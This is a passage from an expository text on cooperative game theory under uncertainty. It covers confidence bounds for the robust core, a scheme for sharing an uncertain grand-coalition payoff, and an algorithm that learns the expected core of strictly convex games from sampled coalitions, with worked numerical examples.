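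With ten players, there are 1,022 smaller coalitions, so each β_S would have to be about 1 in 20,000 for an overall confidence of 95 per cent. Pantazis and colleagues give the same kind of product for coalitions that share one set of samples, but that bound is weaker than it needs to be. If the true distribution is within ε of the common sample, the conditions for all coalitions hold at once, so the confidence is at least 1 − β however many players there are. The number of uncertain quantities is a more serious obstacle, because halving ε at the same confidence takes four times as many samples with one such quantity and about a thousand times as many with ten.

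The method also assumes that the robust core is nonempty and that v(N) is certain. Pantazis and colleagues justify the second assumption by saying that players may know how well full cooperation works while being unsure about smaller groups. This reasoning fits neither the boom-and-slump game nor the investment in servers, where the grand coalition's revenue is the main unknown.

Risk-neutral partners can avoid this problem if they also have a cautious estimate L of the grand coalition's average worth. They promise sums y_i that add up to L and give every coalition at least its highest plausible average, then share the difference v_ω(N) − L equally, whether it is positive or negative. If the true average is at least L, everyone expects at least the promised sum. In the boom-and-slump game, suppose the data show that the trio averages at least 8.7 and the pairs at most 5.7. The partners can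 promise each player 2.9, which gives each pair 5.8. After sharing the difference, each player receives a third of whatever the trio earns.

### Learning by trying out coalitions

Collecting data on every coalition is impractical in a large group. In *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) consider an organiser who knows the grand coalition's average worth and can test one smaller coalition at a time, observing one random payoff per test. The organiser aims to find a split in the expected core with probability at least 1 − δ.

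The algorithm uses the corners of the core, which in a convex game are the payments by order of arrival. For n players, it chooses n orders and repeatedly tests the coalitions that form along each one, so a round takes n² tests, or 400 for 20 players. It averages the results to estimate n corners and returns their centre once the remaining errors are too small to push it outside the core.

For example, suppose three players earn an average of 15 together, 6 in any pair and 0 alone. The orders 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2 give the corners (0, 6, 9), (9, 0, 6) and (6, 9, 0). Their centre is (5, 5, 5), which gives each pair 10, well above the 6 it earns on average by itself, so the centre stays in the core despite moderate errors. Two corners would not be enough, because a small error could put every point between them outside the core. Tran and colleagues prove that with fewer than n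 corners, no point is certain to stay in the core.

The number of samples needed grows only polynomially in the number of players and in log(1/δ), where δ is the risk of failure, so cutting that risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles the logarithm. The number of samples also depends on how strictly convex the game is. In a strictly convex game, a player adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, by at least a fixed positive amount. The core therefore has an interior, so a split can be slightly wrong and still be stable.

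Ordinary convexity does not guarantee this. A game in which players gain nothing from cooperating is convex, but the only split in its core pays each player exactly his own average. Finitely many noisy observations are not enough to determine these averages exactly, and any error leaves somebody underpaid. Tran and colleagues show that no algorithm can find a point in such a flat core from finitely many samples.

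Strict convexity guarantees that the core has an interior, but it is not necessary. The expected boom-and-slump game is not convex, since the third player adds only 3.5 to a pair while the second adds 5.5 to a single player, yet its stable splits can give each player anything from 2 to 3.5. If leaving has even a small cost, a player will not leave over an underpayment smaller than that cost, so an accurate estimate can keep the group together even when the core is a single point.
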